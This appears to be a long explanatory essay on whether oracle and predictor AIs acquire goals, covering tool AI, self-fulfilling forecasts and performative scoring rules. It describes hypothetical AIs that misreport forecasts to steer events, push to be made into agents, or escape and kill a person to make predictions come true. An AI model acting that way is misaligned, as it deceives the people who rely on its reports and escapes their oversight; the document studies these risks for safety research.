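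This reply is right about a system that engineers build from parts they understand. If neither the engineers nor the program writes a comparison between outcomes, the system has none. The reply is weaker for Karnofsky's tool, which contains a planner by design and relies on keeping that planner from influencing its choice of words. The reply also assumes that somebody knows which parts the system has, and engineers who train a system on data may not.

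### Byrnes's oracle that ignores its own effects

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes later proposed a "non-consequentialist oracle," whose specification rules out modeling the effects of its answers. It receives a question, searches its model of the world for a fixed number of steps, and prints its best guess. Byrnes argued that such an oracle could never deceive or manipulate anyone, since both require predicting how the other person will respond.

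The fixed number of steps works much like Bostrom's five-second limit, because the oracle stops whether or not the answer is good. The oracle may still be wrong or repeat a falsehood from its data, but it would not choose the falsehood in order to mislead.

This protection makes Byrnes's oracle worse at questions where its answer changes the outcome. It would recommend the empty side road to every driver and cause a traffic jam. In the town with the bottled water, it might announce a 30% chance of a sell-out, based on earlier storms, and be wrong. It would also give a correct recipe for a weapon, or misread a request for a cure.

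Byrnes suggested a related system that would let people browse the world-model directly, if somebody could make it easy enough to read. A user could look up Alzheimer's disease and find it explained through other concepts, each with its own entry, or ask how journalists and politicians would react to a political movement against squirrels. The user would choose which scenarios to explore, so the system would have no single recommended answer to shape.

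He described how to build his oracle as an open question. A detailed world-model would probably include computers, possibly the one running the oracle, and the designers would have to stop the search from tracing what happens after that computer prints its reply. It is also unclear whether machine learning would produce a system with this blind spot.

### Why people turn tools into agents

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that even if engineers solved all these problems and built a dependable tool, people would still replace it with an agent.

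Part of the argument is economic. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, even an infinitely fast program can only double the system's speed unless the supervisor is removed. Gwern gives the example of "advanced chess", in which humans and programs play as teams. At first the humans chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. By about 2007, teams increasingly won because the opposing human had made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. Customers also want results more than advice. They use a map to reach a destination, and a self-driving car saves them the trouble of following directions.

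Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run next and how long to think will learn more from the same resources. In some experiments, concentrating effort on the cases that prove hardest to measure is at least 50% more efficient than dividing it equally. An agent can also always behave like a tool by only communicating, so the best agent should perform at least as well as the best tool if it has enough data to learn when not to act.

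This last step shows only that agents can reach a higher level of capability, not how large the gap is or whether they are safe. Many of the choices that Gwern counts as agency, such as which part of an image to examine closely, happen entirely inside a computation. A program can make them well without comparing how its possible answers would affect people. One critic replied that training on fixed data to make predictions is hard to beat as a way of turning computing power into intelligence, so agents might rely on a large predictor for most of their thinking.

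*Tools want to become agents*, a post that grew out of a discussion with Daniel Dewey, describes how a tool AI might recommend that it be made into an agent. Suppose someone asks it for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. The AI is one of those resources, and it may be better at the job than anything else its owner has, so the best plan may be to let it act. The "want" in the title is figurative, because a tool that ranks plans by their chances of success would recommend a rival company's AI just as readily if that AI were more capable.

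The pressure Gwern describes likewise gives the people who build and buy these systems reasons to add the ability to act, but it does not give an oracle a preference about the world while it remains an oracle. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that AI companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. That is evidence against Karnofsky's expectation that advanced AI would normally work as a tool.

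Karnofsky considered that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He thought that programmers reckless enough to do so would probably also ignore any theory of Friendly AI, because applying it would slow them down. He believed the appropriate response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

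## The Predictor and the argument that it wants its forecasts to come true

Users ask a Predictor only for the probabilities of future observations, not for advice or a plan. Although this makes it look like the most harmless machine in the 2012 tree, Muehlhauser thought that a very powerful Predictor that knows enough about the real world will calculate its forecasts "in a way that brings about certain real-world states". He found this surprising, because in theory a Predictor just applies Bayes' law, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, on a huge scale. It doesn't search through its possible outputs.

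A Predictor has no written goal, unlike the True Oracle, and no planner, unlike Karnofsky's tool. If it still acquires a goal about the world, designers cannot make an oracle safe just by leaving out the parts that pursue goals.

### An exchange in April 2011

The argument seems to go back to an April 2011 LessWrong comment by roystgnr. Another member had proposed a safe oracle that would only continue sequences. Its owners could feed it everything the Singularity Institute had published, let it predict the institute's future publications, and read whichever predicted publication solved Friendly AI. Someone in the discussion argued that a box that only predicts the next bit would have no reason to manipulate its operators.

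roystgnr first replied that the future would be much easier to predict without "all those random humans mucking it up". The other person objected that the box is not trying to make the world less variable. It only applies a formula to its data. Could roystgnr explain the danger more technically?

The technical version starts with a program that has the numbers y₁ to y₄ and a good rule for calculating the next one. People read its forecast, x₅, and act on it, so the real y₅ now depends on x₅ as well as on the earlier numbers. The old rule starts to fail, and a program that learns from its errors will need a new one, of the form x₅ = f(y₁, y₂, y₃, y₄, x₅). The forecast appears on both sides of the equation, so the program has to find a fixed point, which roystgnr called "a self-fulfilling prophecy".

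This version needs only a program that learns and people who listen to it, not a machine that dislikes unpredictable humans. The effects could still be serious. roystgnr suggested that if the police raided the home of everybody on a list of likely killers, the list might have to be much longer than in a world without oracles.

### How Solomonoff induction makes a forecast

Muehlhauser suggested that very accurate and general Predictors might use the theory of universal induction that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. The theory treats all observations as one long string of 0s and 1s, and forecasts the next bit as follows:

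1. List every computer program that prints a string of bits.
2. Discard every program whose output contradicts the observations so far.
3. Give each remaining program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so that simpler explanations count for more.
4. Add up the weights of the programs that print 0 next, do the same for those that print 1, and announce the two shares as probabilities.

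Suppose the observations are 010101 and only two programs fit them. One is 10 bits long and alternates forever, so it prints 0 next. The other is 13 bits long and alternates for six bits, then prints only 1s. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so the forecast probability of a 0 is 8/9, or about 89%. If the next bit is 0, the longer program drops out.

Infinitely many programs fit any set of observations, and no computer can finish the calculation, because no general method can tell which programs will ever print another bit. Engineers could build only an approximation. But even the ideal calculation chooses only among explanations of the data. It does not compare what different announcements would cause.

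Muehlhauser shared Yudkowsky's worry that a machine running so many programs might come across a hostile AI, and added that it might simulate people who suffer. These dangers would exist even if nobody read the forecast, so they are separate from the claim that the Predictor has a goal. A commenter under the post thought such an accident extremely unlikely and complained that people were treating mathematics as a description of real machines.

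### The 2012 argument, step by step

Muehlhauser's version concerns a Predictor P that people ask about some future data d. With its steps written out separately, it runs as follows:

1. P has a great deal of data about the real world, including the people who consult it.
2. From these data, P infers a model of the world, M, and gives M nearly all of its probability.
3. M contains a model of P answering our questions, because P's answers affect the world and P could not predict accurately without taking them into account.
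4. P(d), the probability that P assigns to d, is therefore roughly the probability that M produces d.
5. Whether M produces d depends on how P's answer affects the rest of M.
6. So P(d) depends on the predicted effect of announcing P(d).
7. P therefore "selects" forecasts that make themselves accurate, and has an implicit goal that the world should match them.

If the first three steps are true, the argument is sound as far as step 6. The forecaster in the bottled-water town also had to allow for its own effects. Step 7 adds that P chooses among possible forecasts and prefers a world that matches them. Muehlhauser put "selects" in quotation marks, but his conclusion depends on that word.

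A reader of the post put the conclusion more strongly, saying that the Predictor would announce whichever forecast is most likely to stay true after people hear it, and so behave like an oracle in Greek mythology, sometimes with disastrous results. This would require the machine to rank its possible forecasts, and nothing in steps 1 to 6 gives it a ranking. Another reader wanted a theorem, which nobody in the discussion supplied, showing that certain Predictors become agents that maximise expected utility, meaning that they choose whatever scores best on average by some measure.

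Muehlhauser repeated his warning that a narrow channel offers little protection, and added that people would struggle to interpret the forecasts without letting them influence their behaviour. He doubted that any general method other than drastically limiting a Predictor's power could prevent it from seeking goals. But a narrow channel is dangerous in this way only if something in the machine chooses the output for its effects.

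### A bank run with two correct forecasts

Suppose a Predictor publishes the chance of a run on a sound bank this week. If the figure is below 50%, depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 5%. If it is 50% or more, they hurry to withdraw their money and the chance is 95%. The reaction function has the same shape as the one for bottled water:

- f(p) = 0.05 if p is below 0.5
- f(p) = 0.95 if p is 0.5 or more

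In terms of the 2012 argument, d is a run, p is P(d), and f(p) is the probability that M produces a run after P announces p. Steps 4 to 6 then reduce to p = f(p), which has two solutions, 0.05 and 0.95.

To calculate the chance of a run, P needs the forecast that depositors will read, which is the same forecast it is calculating. If P enters 0.05 into the model, the model returns 0.05, and if P enters 0.95, it returns 0.95. The argument's assumptions about P and M hold in both cases, so they cannot show that P prefers a run to calm or calm to a run.

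One commenter under the post concluded that a simple Predictor is "incomplete". Before the program can give an answer, somebody has to add a rule for such cases. Choosing the forecast that scores best for accuracy is one possible rule, but there are many others:

| Rule | Forecast | Does the rule rank outcomes in the world? |
|---|---|---|
| Start from 2%, the rate of past runs, and replace p with f(p) until it stops changing | 5% | No |
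| Start from 60%, based on this week's rumours, and do the same | 95% | No |
| Toss a coin between the correct forecasts | 5% or 95% | No |
| Announce the lowest correct number | 5% | No |
| Announce the correct forecast that costs depositors least | 5% | Yes |

The rule of announcing the lowest number doesn't amount to a stable preference about banks, because its effect depends on how people word the question. If somebody asks for the chance that the bank will avoid a run, the correct forecasts are again 5% and 95%, and the Predictor following this rule announces 5%, which now causes the run.

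A program can also cause a disaster without preferring one. If it starts from a forecast of 60%, it settles on 95% and ruins a sound bank. Over thousands of forecasts, such accidents would push events in different directions, while a program with a goal would keep pushing them the same way. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a post on possible designs, therefore warns against an oracle that "systematically chooses between different fixed points to achieve a goal".

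Questions that call for text can have far more than two correct answers. Suppose the Singularity Institute had used the sequence-continuing oracle of 2011 and published whatever paper it predicted. Any plausible mistake that the institute was willing to publish would have been as accurate a prediction as a real solution to Friendly AI.

The Predictor's influence would also be hard to detect from its record. If it announced a 95% chance of a run at each of 100 sound banks, about 95 would suffer runs, and its forecasts would look excellent. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares this kind of situation to an echo chamber, because the data people collect after the announcement never contradict the forecast. Somebody would have to find out what happens to similar banks after a low forecast, or no forecast, to discover that most of the runs were avoidable.

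### One correct forecast, or none

If p = f(p) has exactly one solution, a Predictor has only one correct forecast to give, but the result may still be terrible. One of roystgnr's examples was a forecast of a third world war, which could lead frightened governments to build up their weapons or attack first. Suppose the chance of war is 10% if nobody publishes a forecast, and f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p if somebody publishes a forecast of p. A forecast of 10% would be wrong, because announcing it would raise the chance to 18%. The only correct forecast is 50%, because 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5.

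An accurate public Predictor would therefore make war five times as likely, even though it has no preference for war and only one correct number to announce. The people who run it could avoid this by keeping the forecast secret. Because the added risk comes from their decision to publish, using a machine without goals would not prevent it.

A commenter under the 2012 post raised the opposite case, in which no forecast is correct. Let f(p) = 1 if p is below 0.5, and f(p) = 0 otherwise, so that the event is certain to happen if the Predictor announces 20% and certain not to happen if it announces 80%. A forecast of 50% has the smallest squared error, but the event then never happens, so even this forecast is off by 50 percentage points.

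*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a simple machine, a box with a green light and a red one. When somebody feeds it the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and vice versa. Even a perfect predictor that knew the laws of physics and the complete state of a universe in which the past fixes the future apparently couldn't give the box a correct prediction. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined such an intelligence in 1814 and argued that it could predict everything.

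More data or computing power would not help, because the box acts after it receives the prediction. There is no contradiction, because the prediction can be wrong or the box can break. Ismael argues that the puzzle arises from imagining a predictor that is part of the universe yet knows the universe's total state. Such a predictor can never establish that it has collected all the facts, and something it has missed could change what happens next.

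The predictor might still understand the box perfectly. It could know that announcing "green" leads to red and announcing "red" leads to green, and write both facts in a sealed notebook. But it cannot tell the box correctly which light will flash. Likewise, a Predictor facing the commenter's reaction function will be inaccurate if it has to announce a single probability, whatever its goals.

### The older debate in social science

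Economists and sociologists debated these cases long before anyone discussed oracle AI. In his 1928 thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with statistics and economic theory alone. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, he reasoned that a forecast with enough authority would change economic activity and so invalidate itself. He saw this as a problem for all predictions about society.

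The sociologist Robert Merton made the "self-fulfilling prophecy" famous in 1948. His definition, quoted in *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024), begins with "a false definition of the situation" that leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. This definition is narrower than that of a fixed point. If the sound bank would have had a 5% chance of a run without any announcement, a forecast of 95% fits Merton's definition, because it was false until people believed it. A forecast of 5% is also a fixed point, but it doesn't fit his definition, because it leaves the chance of a run unchanged.

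The philosopher Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect". In the Greek legend, an oracle foretells that Oedipus will kill his father, and the family's attempt to escape the prophecy helps fulfil it. In his Nobel lecture, quoted in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), Milton Friedman later listed such prophecies with Gödel's theorem in mathematics and Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in physics as examples of the limits of knowledge.

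In 1954, two papers showed that Morgenstern had been too pessimistic. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani studied prices, while Herbert Simon studied elections, where a poll can attract voters to the leading candidate or win sympathy for the one behind. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, which may. All three concluded that a correct public prediction exists if the reaction is continuous, with no sudden jumps.

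The proof for a single probability uses the gap f(p) − p. At p = 0 the gap is zero or positive, because f(0) cannot be less than 0. At p = 1 it is zero or negative, because f(1) cannot be more than 1. If f is continuous, the gap cannot change sign without passing through zero, so there is some p where f(p) = p. The commenter's reaction function has no such point because it jumps from 1 to 0 exactly where the gap would otherwise have reached zero.

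*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives a formula for an election in which a confident forecast keeps some of the favourite's voters at home. Let q be the favourite's chance of winning without a forecast. After the forecast p, the chance becomes f(p) = 0.5s + (1 − s)q, where s = 4(p − 0.5)². A forecast of 50% leaves the chance at q, while a forecast of 0% or 100% moves it to 50%. If q is 90%, announcing 90% reduces the favourite's chance to about 64%. The only forecast that is still correct after it is announced is about 77.7%, so a Predictor that announces it is allowing for the voters' reaction without choosing between outcomes.

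*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) stresses that the 1954 papers showed only that a correct public forecast was possible. It also cites critics such as Henshel, who argued that real social reactions are rarely continuous. Continuity is more plausible for a large crowd, in which some people react to a forecast of 45% and others only to 55%, than for a single official who acts when a number crosses a fixed threshold.

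The theorem also guarantees only that there is at least one correct forecast, so there can be several. Suppose depositors react more gradually, so that the chance of a run rises in a straight line from 5% to 95% as the forecast goes from 45% to 55%. The reaction is now continuous, and 50% becomes a third correct forecast, since announcing it leads to a 50% chance of a run. This forecast is unstable, because announcing 51% leads to a chance of 59%, and announcing 59% leads to a chance of 95%.

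*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a founder asks an oracle how likely her company is to succeed. Investors will read the answer, and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each prove correct if the oracle gave it, although 0.8 only precariously. Heitzig considers the main problem to be that several answers would be correct, rather than whether a correct answer exists. Any rule for picking one gives the oracle some discretion, which a capable system could learn to use for its own ends. This is a good reason to examine the rule closely, but it does not show that every system with such a rule has ends of its own.

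### Accurate forecasts without continuous reactions

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) removes the need for continuity by letting the forecaster randomise and requiring only that its forecasts be calibrated, which roughly means that events given a probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time. Perdomo proves that a program can efficiently learn to make calibrated forecasts however people react, even if it can learn about their reactions only by announcing forecasts and watching what happens.

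A very simple program shows how this can work when no single forecast is correct. Its forecast each day is the share of earlier days on which the event happened. If the share is below 50%, the event happens and the share rises. If it is 50% or more, the event doesn't happen and the share falls. The forecasts soon stay close to 50%, and the event happens on about half the days. An observer who rounds the forecasts to the nearest 10% would find them perfectly calibrated, although each day's forecast is off by about 50 percentage points.

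Perdomo's proof uses more sophisticated programs, which meet stricter tests. But even an exactly calibrated forecast can be useless. The commenter who raised the case without a fixed point also mentioned its opposite, f(p) = p, in which any probability the forecaster announces becomes the true one. Announcing 50% gives the event a 50% chance, so the forecast is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help predict whether the event will happen. Announcing 0% or 100% would determine the outcome and eliminate the error. Perdomo shows in general that a forecaster can pass every calibration test and still have the largest average error that any forecaster could have.

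A forecaster can therefore be calibrated without trying to make the world more predictable. Rewarding it for keeping its errors small might give it an incentive to try, depending on how people train it.

### Objections about self-reference

Several commenters doubted that a Predictor would reason about itself as the 2012 argument requires. One asked about Levin search, a computable relative of Solomonoff induction that tries programs according to their length and running time. Levin search seems to treat correct and incorrect forecasts alike, so the commenter saw no reason to think it would want to be right.

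The best reply is that induction selects for accuracy among explanations of the data, not among forecasts. Once the data include the effects of earlier forecasts, the surviving explanations will describe those effects. In the bank example, the surviving explanation would be that runs follow 5% of low forecasts and 95% of high ones. This supports step 6, because the Predictor has learned about its own influence. It does not support step 7, because the explanation is equally accurate whichever forecast the Predictor announces.

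A participant in *How (and why) would an AI develop a desire to escape* gave an example of what a planner would add. Without escaping, an AI might predict what a person will do with 90% reliability, but if it could escape and kill the person, its "prediction" would be 100% reliable. The earlier point that a planner does not appear by itself was a reply to this example. Similarly, a commenter under Muehlhauser's post suspected that people were imagining how they themselves would design a good Predictor to maximise accuracy. A real Predictor might be unable to use its influence to improve its accuracy, and in that sense be "broken as an optimizer".

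In a discussion of Karnofsky's tool AI, somebody replied that a program's algorithm might in effect estimate how accurate each possible prediction would be if the program made it, and then pick the best one, even if nobody had labelled this a goal. The other person thought such a design unlikely because it would need a powerful predictor as a component, and an engineer who wanted forecasts could use that component alone. Like the point about planners, this objection is less persuasive for a system that engineers train.

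Another objection is that a self-modeling Predictor would never finish its forecast. If it is about to answer A, it predicts that B will happen, so it should answer B, but then it predicts C, and so on. Eventually it must either run out of memory or use a simplified model of itself that leaves out its predictions.

But the Predictor doesn't need a complete copy of itself. Depositors react to the number it publishes, not to the calculation behind it, so it only needs to predict how they will respond to a forecast such as 5% or 95%. It can learn this from past forecasts and then solve p = f(p). The objection is stronger when no solution exists. With the commenter's reaction function, a Predictor that repeatedly replaces p with f(p) will alternate between 0 and 1 forever unless the designers make it stop.

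An exact Solomonoff predictor avoids the argument for a different reason. It uses only computable explanations of the world but is itself uncomputable, so none of its explanations can contain an exact copy of it, and step 3 is false. In the 2011 exchange, the person who had questioned roystgnr at first thought this solved the problem, but then realised a computable approximation could have a model of itself. Any predictor that engineers can build would be computable, so this objection would not apply to it.

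A Predictor may have a model of itself without recognising it as such. M might contain a computer that publishes forecasts about the bank, while P treats that computer as just another part of the world. Suppose P thinks there is a 70% chance that the computer will publish 5% and a 30% chance that it will publish 95%. P would then announce that the chance of a run is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 95% = 32%. The depositors would stay calm, and the real chance would be 5%.

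With enough experience, P could notice that the computer always publishes exactly what P just calculated. It would then have reason to treat the two as the same machine, so its failure to recognize itself may not last. In the meantime, the error makes P less accurate, but it doesn't suggest that P wants to influence the depositors.

One commenter suggested that a Predictor could answer "LOOPY" instead of giving a forecast whenever the forecast would change too much depending on what it announced. The designers would set the limit in advance, so the Predictor would never need to choose among the correct forecasts. Others proposed asking what would happen if the Predictor gave no answer, an idea developed in later designs.

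But "LOOPY" is also an announcement that people can react to. If depositors read that their bank's safety depends on the Predictor's forecast, some may withdraw their money immediately. Heitzig therefore counts a refusal to answer as an output that people react to, and proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities fixed by a rule. A warning of circularity would still be true after a bank run, because it means only that the forecast affects the outcome. But people would receive it most often on the public questions where forecasts have the most influence, including wars, elections and financial crises.

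## A forecaster rewarded for accuracy

The 2012 argument did not specify how a Predictor chooses among the forecasts it could announce. One obvious rule is to pick the forecast with the best expected score. Engineers could program this rule directly. Training might also produce it, but that is a separate question. A forecaster that follows the rule has a goal about the world, though it differs from the one Muehlhauser described.

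### What the penalty rewards

Suppose the forecaster's penalty is again the squared gap between its forecast p and the outcome. Once the forecaster has announced p, the event happens with probability f(p) and the penalty is (1 − p)². Otherwise the penalty is p². The expected penalty is therefore:

L(p) = f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p²

Multiplying this out and rearranging it gives:

L(p) = (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p))

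The term (p − f(p))² is the error, which is zero when the forecast is correct. The term f(p)(1 − f(p)) measures how unpredictable the event is. It is zero if the event is certain or impossible, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the chance is 50%. If nobody reacts to the forecast, the forecaster can reduce only the error, so it scores best by forecasting honestly. If people do react, its forecast can also make the event more predictable, which may improve its score by more than the error worsens it.

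Suppose a newspaper's forecaster publishes the chance that a chain of shops will go bankrupt this year. Suppliers who read a gloomy forecast demand payment in advance, which makes bankruptcy more likely. The actual chance of bankruptcy is 10% if the forecast is zero, and it rises by 7 percentage points for every 10 points the forecast rises, so a forecast of p makes the chance f(p) = 0.1 + 0.7p. The expected penalty is then L(p) = 0.1 + 0.5p − 0.4p².

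| Announced forecast | Chance after the announcement | Error | Unpredictability | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.100 |
| 10% | 17% | 0.005 | 0.141 | 0.146 |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 60% | 52% | 0.006 | 0.250 | 0.256 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |

The only self-fulfilling forecast is 1/3, the solution of p = 0.1 + 0.7p, and its expected penalty is about 0.222. Announcing 0% has less than half that expected penalty, although one in ten such chains then goes bankrupt. Even announcing certain bankruptcy has a lower expected penalty than the honest forecast of 1/3.

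A forecaster that wanted its forecasts to come true would minimise only the error and announce 1/3. The forecaster with the best score makes a false report because the false report makes the world more predictable. Heitzig describes a possible hidden goal of this kind as "a taste for worlds that are easier to predict".

This preference helps the shops only by coincidence. The unpredictability term is the same for a 10% chance of bankruptcy as for a 90% chance, so the forecaster has no incentive to prefer that the shops survive. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the preference can do harm. A newspaper publishes a probability p of a bank run, and its readers' reactions change the actual probability to f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would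 each be accurate.

As in the bottled-water town, the correct forecasts of 10% and 90% both carry an expected penalty of 0.09. But if the forecaster announces that a run is certain, the chance of one becomes 94.6% and the expected penalty is only 0.054, the lowest of any forecast. It would therefore make that announcement and very probably cause a run, even though a forecast of 10% would have been correct.

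Hudson (2024) gives an extreme version of the worry in *Joint Scoring Rules*, noting that a dead human is much more predictable than a live one. A forecaster that can only publish a number could cause deaths only if readers reacted to some number in a deadly way, so the danger depends on what the audience might do. It also depends on whether the forecaster looks for new ways to influence people, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open how much computation it would devote to that.

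### Stable and optimal forecasts

In their 2020 paper on performative prediction, Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt distinguished two senses in which a prediction can be the best one. Oesterheld and colleagues apply the distinction to probabilities:

- A forecast p is performatively stable if no other forecast would score better while the chance of the event stayed at f(p).
- A forecast p is performatively optimal if no other forecast scores better when the chance changes along with the forecast.

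In the example of the shops, a forecast of 1/3 is stable, because no other forecast would do as well if the chance of bankruptcy stayed at 1/3. A forecast of 0% is optimal but not stable. It leads to a 10% chance of bankruptcy, and if the chance stayed there, changing the forecast to 10% would reduce the penalty from 0.10 to 0.09. But announcing 10% actually raises the chance to 17% and the penalty to 0.146.

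A scoring rule is strictly proper if, when nobody reacts to the forecast, an honest report scores better on average than any other. Under such a rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the self-fulfilling ones. As before, a forecaster can reach one by repeatedly replacing p with f(p). If it starts at 0%, it moves to 10%, then 17%, 21.9% and 25.3%, and approaches 33.3%. At each step it corrects its error without considering how the correction will change the probability again.

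Oesterheld and colleagues also describe the difference as a game. One player chooses the forecast, and the other chooses a probability to match the world's reaction. If they choose at the same time, neither player will be content with its choice only if the forecast is stable. If the forecaster goes first and anticipates the reply, it chooses the optimal forecast. Both versions require a good understanding of the audience, but only the forecaster that goes first uses it to influence how the audience reacts.

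### Why changing the scoring rule does not remove the incentive

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule, including the squared penalty, avoids this problem in general. For any such rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reaction function for which that probability is the only self-fulfilling forecast, yet some other report scores higher.

The proof begins with an audience so suggestible that the probability of the event, f(p), always equals the forecast, p. Every forecast is then accurate, so the forecaster chooses the one with the highest expected score. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, that forecast is never strictly between 0 and 1, because moving it toward at least one of those extremes would raise the expected score.

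If the audience is slightly less suggestible, each result moves a little from the forecast toward a fixed probability, such as 1/3. That probability becomes the only self-fulfilling forecast. But the scores of the other forecasts change only slightly, so a more extreme forecast still gets the best score. The reaction function for the shops has this form, because 0.1 + 0.7p equals 0.7p + 0.3 × 1/3.

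These cases are common. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a reaction function is drawn at random from a smooth and sufficiently varied family, then with probability one, no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both self-fulfilling and optimal. This happens under the squared penalty because a misreport of one percentage point near a self-fulfilling forecast adds only 0.0001 to the error term, but usually changes the unpredictability by much more. The forecaster therefore gains by moving at least slightly away from the truth.

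### How large the errors can be

For the squared penalty, calculus gives the size of the misreport. If the best forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1, it satisfies:

p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½)

Here f′(p) is the slope of the reaction function, which is how many points the event's probability changes for each one-point change in the forecast. The forecast is wrong by the slope multiplied by the forecast's distance from 50%. Since that distance is at most 50 points, the error is at most half the steepest slope. The general bound that Oesterheld and colleagues prove gives the same limit when the best forecast is 0% or 100%. For example, if a 10-point change in the forecast never changes the event's probability by more than 1 point, the forecast will be wrong by at most 5 points.

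The next table keeps the self-fulfilling forecast at 1/3 and changes only how strongly people react.

| Slope | Forecast with the best score | Chance after the announcement | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 31.3% | 33.1% | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 20.8% | 29.6% | 8.8 |
| 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 20 |
| 0.7 | 0% | 10% | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0% | 3.3% | 3.3 |

As the audience becomes more suggestible, the forecast's error grows at first and then shrinks, because a very suggestible audience makes almost any forecast come true. But the forecaster's effect on the world keeps growing. At a slope of 0.9, the forecast is wrong by only 3.3 points, yet the forecaster has reduced the chance of bankruptcy to 3.3%, from the 33.3% that would follow an honest forecast.

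Oesterheld and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the slope is 0.97 and the only self-fulfilling forecast is 80%. Under the squared penalty, the forecaster would announce 0%, and the event would happen 2.4% of the time. The forecaster's accurate record would again hide its influence. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that as the slope approaches 1, no scoring rule can limit how far the best report lies from the self-fulfilling one.

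The choice of rule still affects the size of the error. The logarithmic rule rewards a forecaster with the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and developers use an equivalent measure to train language models. For events with two outcomes, the error under the logarithmic rule is at most about 22% of the steepest slope, compared with 50% under the squared penalty. In the same comparison, the squared penalty often favours forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% for events that are neither impossible nor certain, and the logarithmic rule avoids this.

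Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts of events with five possible outcomes to see how large the errors typically are. They generated 1,000 random linear reaction functions and searched for the best report for each under the squared penalty, abandoning 52 runs that took longer than two minutes. In the remaining 948 runs, the average distance between the report and the true probabilities was 0.100, which is about the distance produced by overstating one outcome by 7 percentage points and understating another by 7. In a quarter of the runs, the distance was more than 0.138. The average distance between the report and the self-fulfilling forecast was 0.152.

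The strength of the reaction explained only part of the variation in the error (correlation 0.31). The error correlated more strongly (0.41) with how far the self-fulfilling forecast was from giving every outcome the same probability. These runs show that substantial errors don't require a specially designed audience, but they give little indication of how large the errors would be in practice, because real people don't react according to random matrices.

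### Scoring rules that keep forecasts nearly honest

For an event that either happens or doesn't, designers can make the error as small as they like if they know a limit on how strongly people react. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential rule, which in simplified form pays the forecaster:

- e^(Kp)(1/K + 1 − p) if the event happens
- e^(Kp)(1/K − p) if it does not

The designers choose the constant K. If the best forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1, it now satisfies p − f(p) = f′(p)/K, so a larger K makes the error smaller. With K = 70, the forecaster in the shops example announces 36.7%, and the chance of bankruptcy becomes 35.7%. The error is one percentage point, compared with ten under the squared penalty.

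The drawback is that the stakes vary enormously with the true probability. With K = 70, a misreport of a given size reduces the expected reward about 117,000 times as much when the true chance is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. An AI trained with such a rule might forecast badly wherever the stakes are low. They also prove that designers can't avoid this with a different formula, because every rule with the same guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially.

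A nearly honest forecaster may still steer events. When several forecasts would be self-fulfilling, the exponential rule rewards the highest one most. In the bank example, where the self-fulfilling forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%, the forecaster would announce slightly more than 90%. It would be almost exactly right, and the bank would probably suffer a run. If the newspaper instead asked for the chance that the bank avoids a run, the rule would give the highest reward for a forecast that makes a run unlikely. The designers could use this by always asking about the outcome they want, but they would then have to decide which outcomes are good, a decision that a neutral oracle was supposed to make unnecessary.

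With three or more outcomes, such as a win, a draw and a loss, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every audience with a given strength of reaction. The forecaster can change its report in a direction that barely lowers its score, while the audience's reaction moves the real probabilities in a direction that raises it. But the error proved unavoidable is tiny, only about 1.3% of the slope for weak reactions, so the theorem doesn't show that every practical rule must perform badly.

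### Human forecasters and forecasts that defeat themselves

In the examples so far, forecasting an event made it more likely. Warnings often have the opposite effect. In the Bible, Jonah announces the destruction of Nineveh, its people repent, and the city survives. *Prediction Performativity and Potential Outcomes* contrasts a forecast that someone has a high risk of unemployment, which can fulfil itself, with a forecast that a pneumonia patient is at low risk, which can defeat itself by misleading the staff who decide which patients need urgent care.

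Suppose a teacher tells a student how likely she is to fail an exam, and a stronger warning makes her study harder. If her chance of failing is f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p when the teacher announces p, the honest forecast is 40%, because announcing 40% makes the chance 40%. A teacher who wanted the lowest expected squared penalty would announce 42.5%, and this exaggeration would help the student by lowering her chance of failing to 38.75%.

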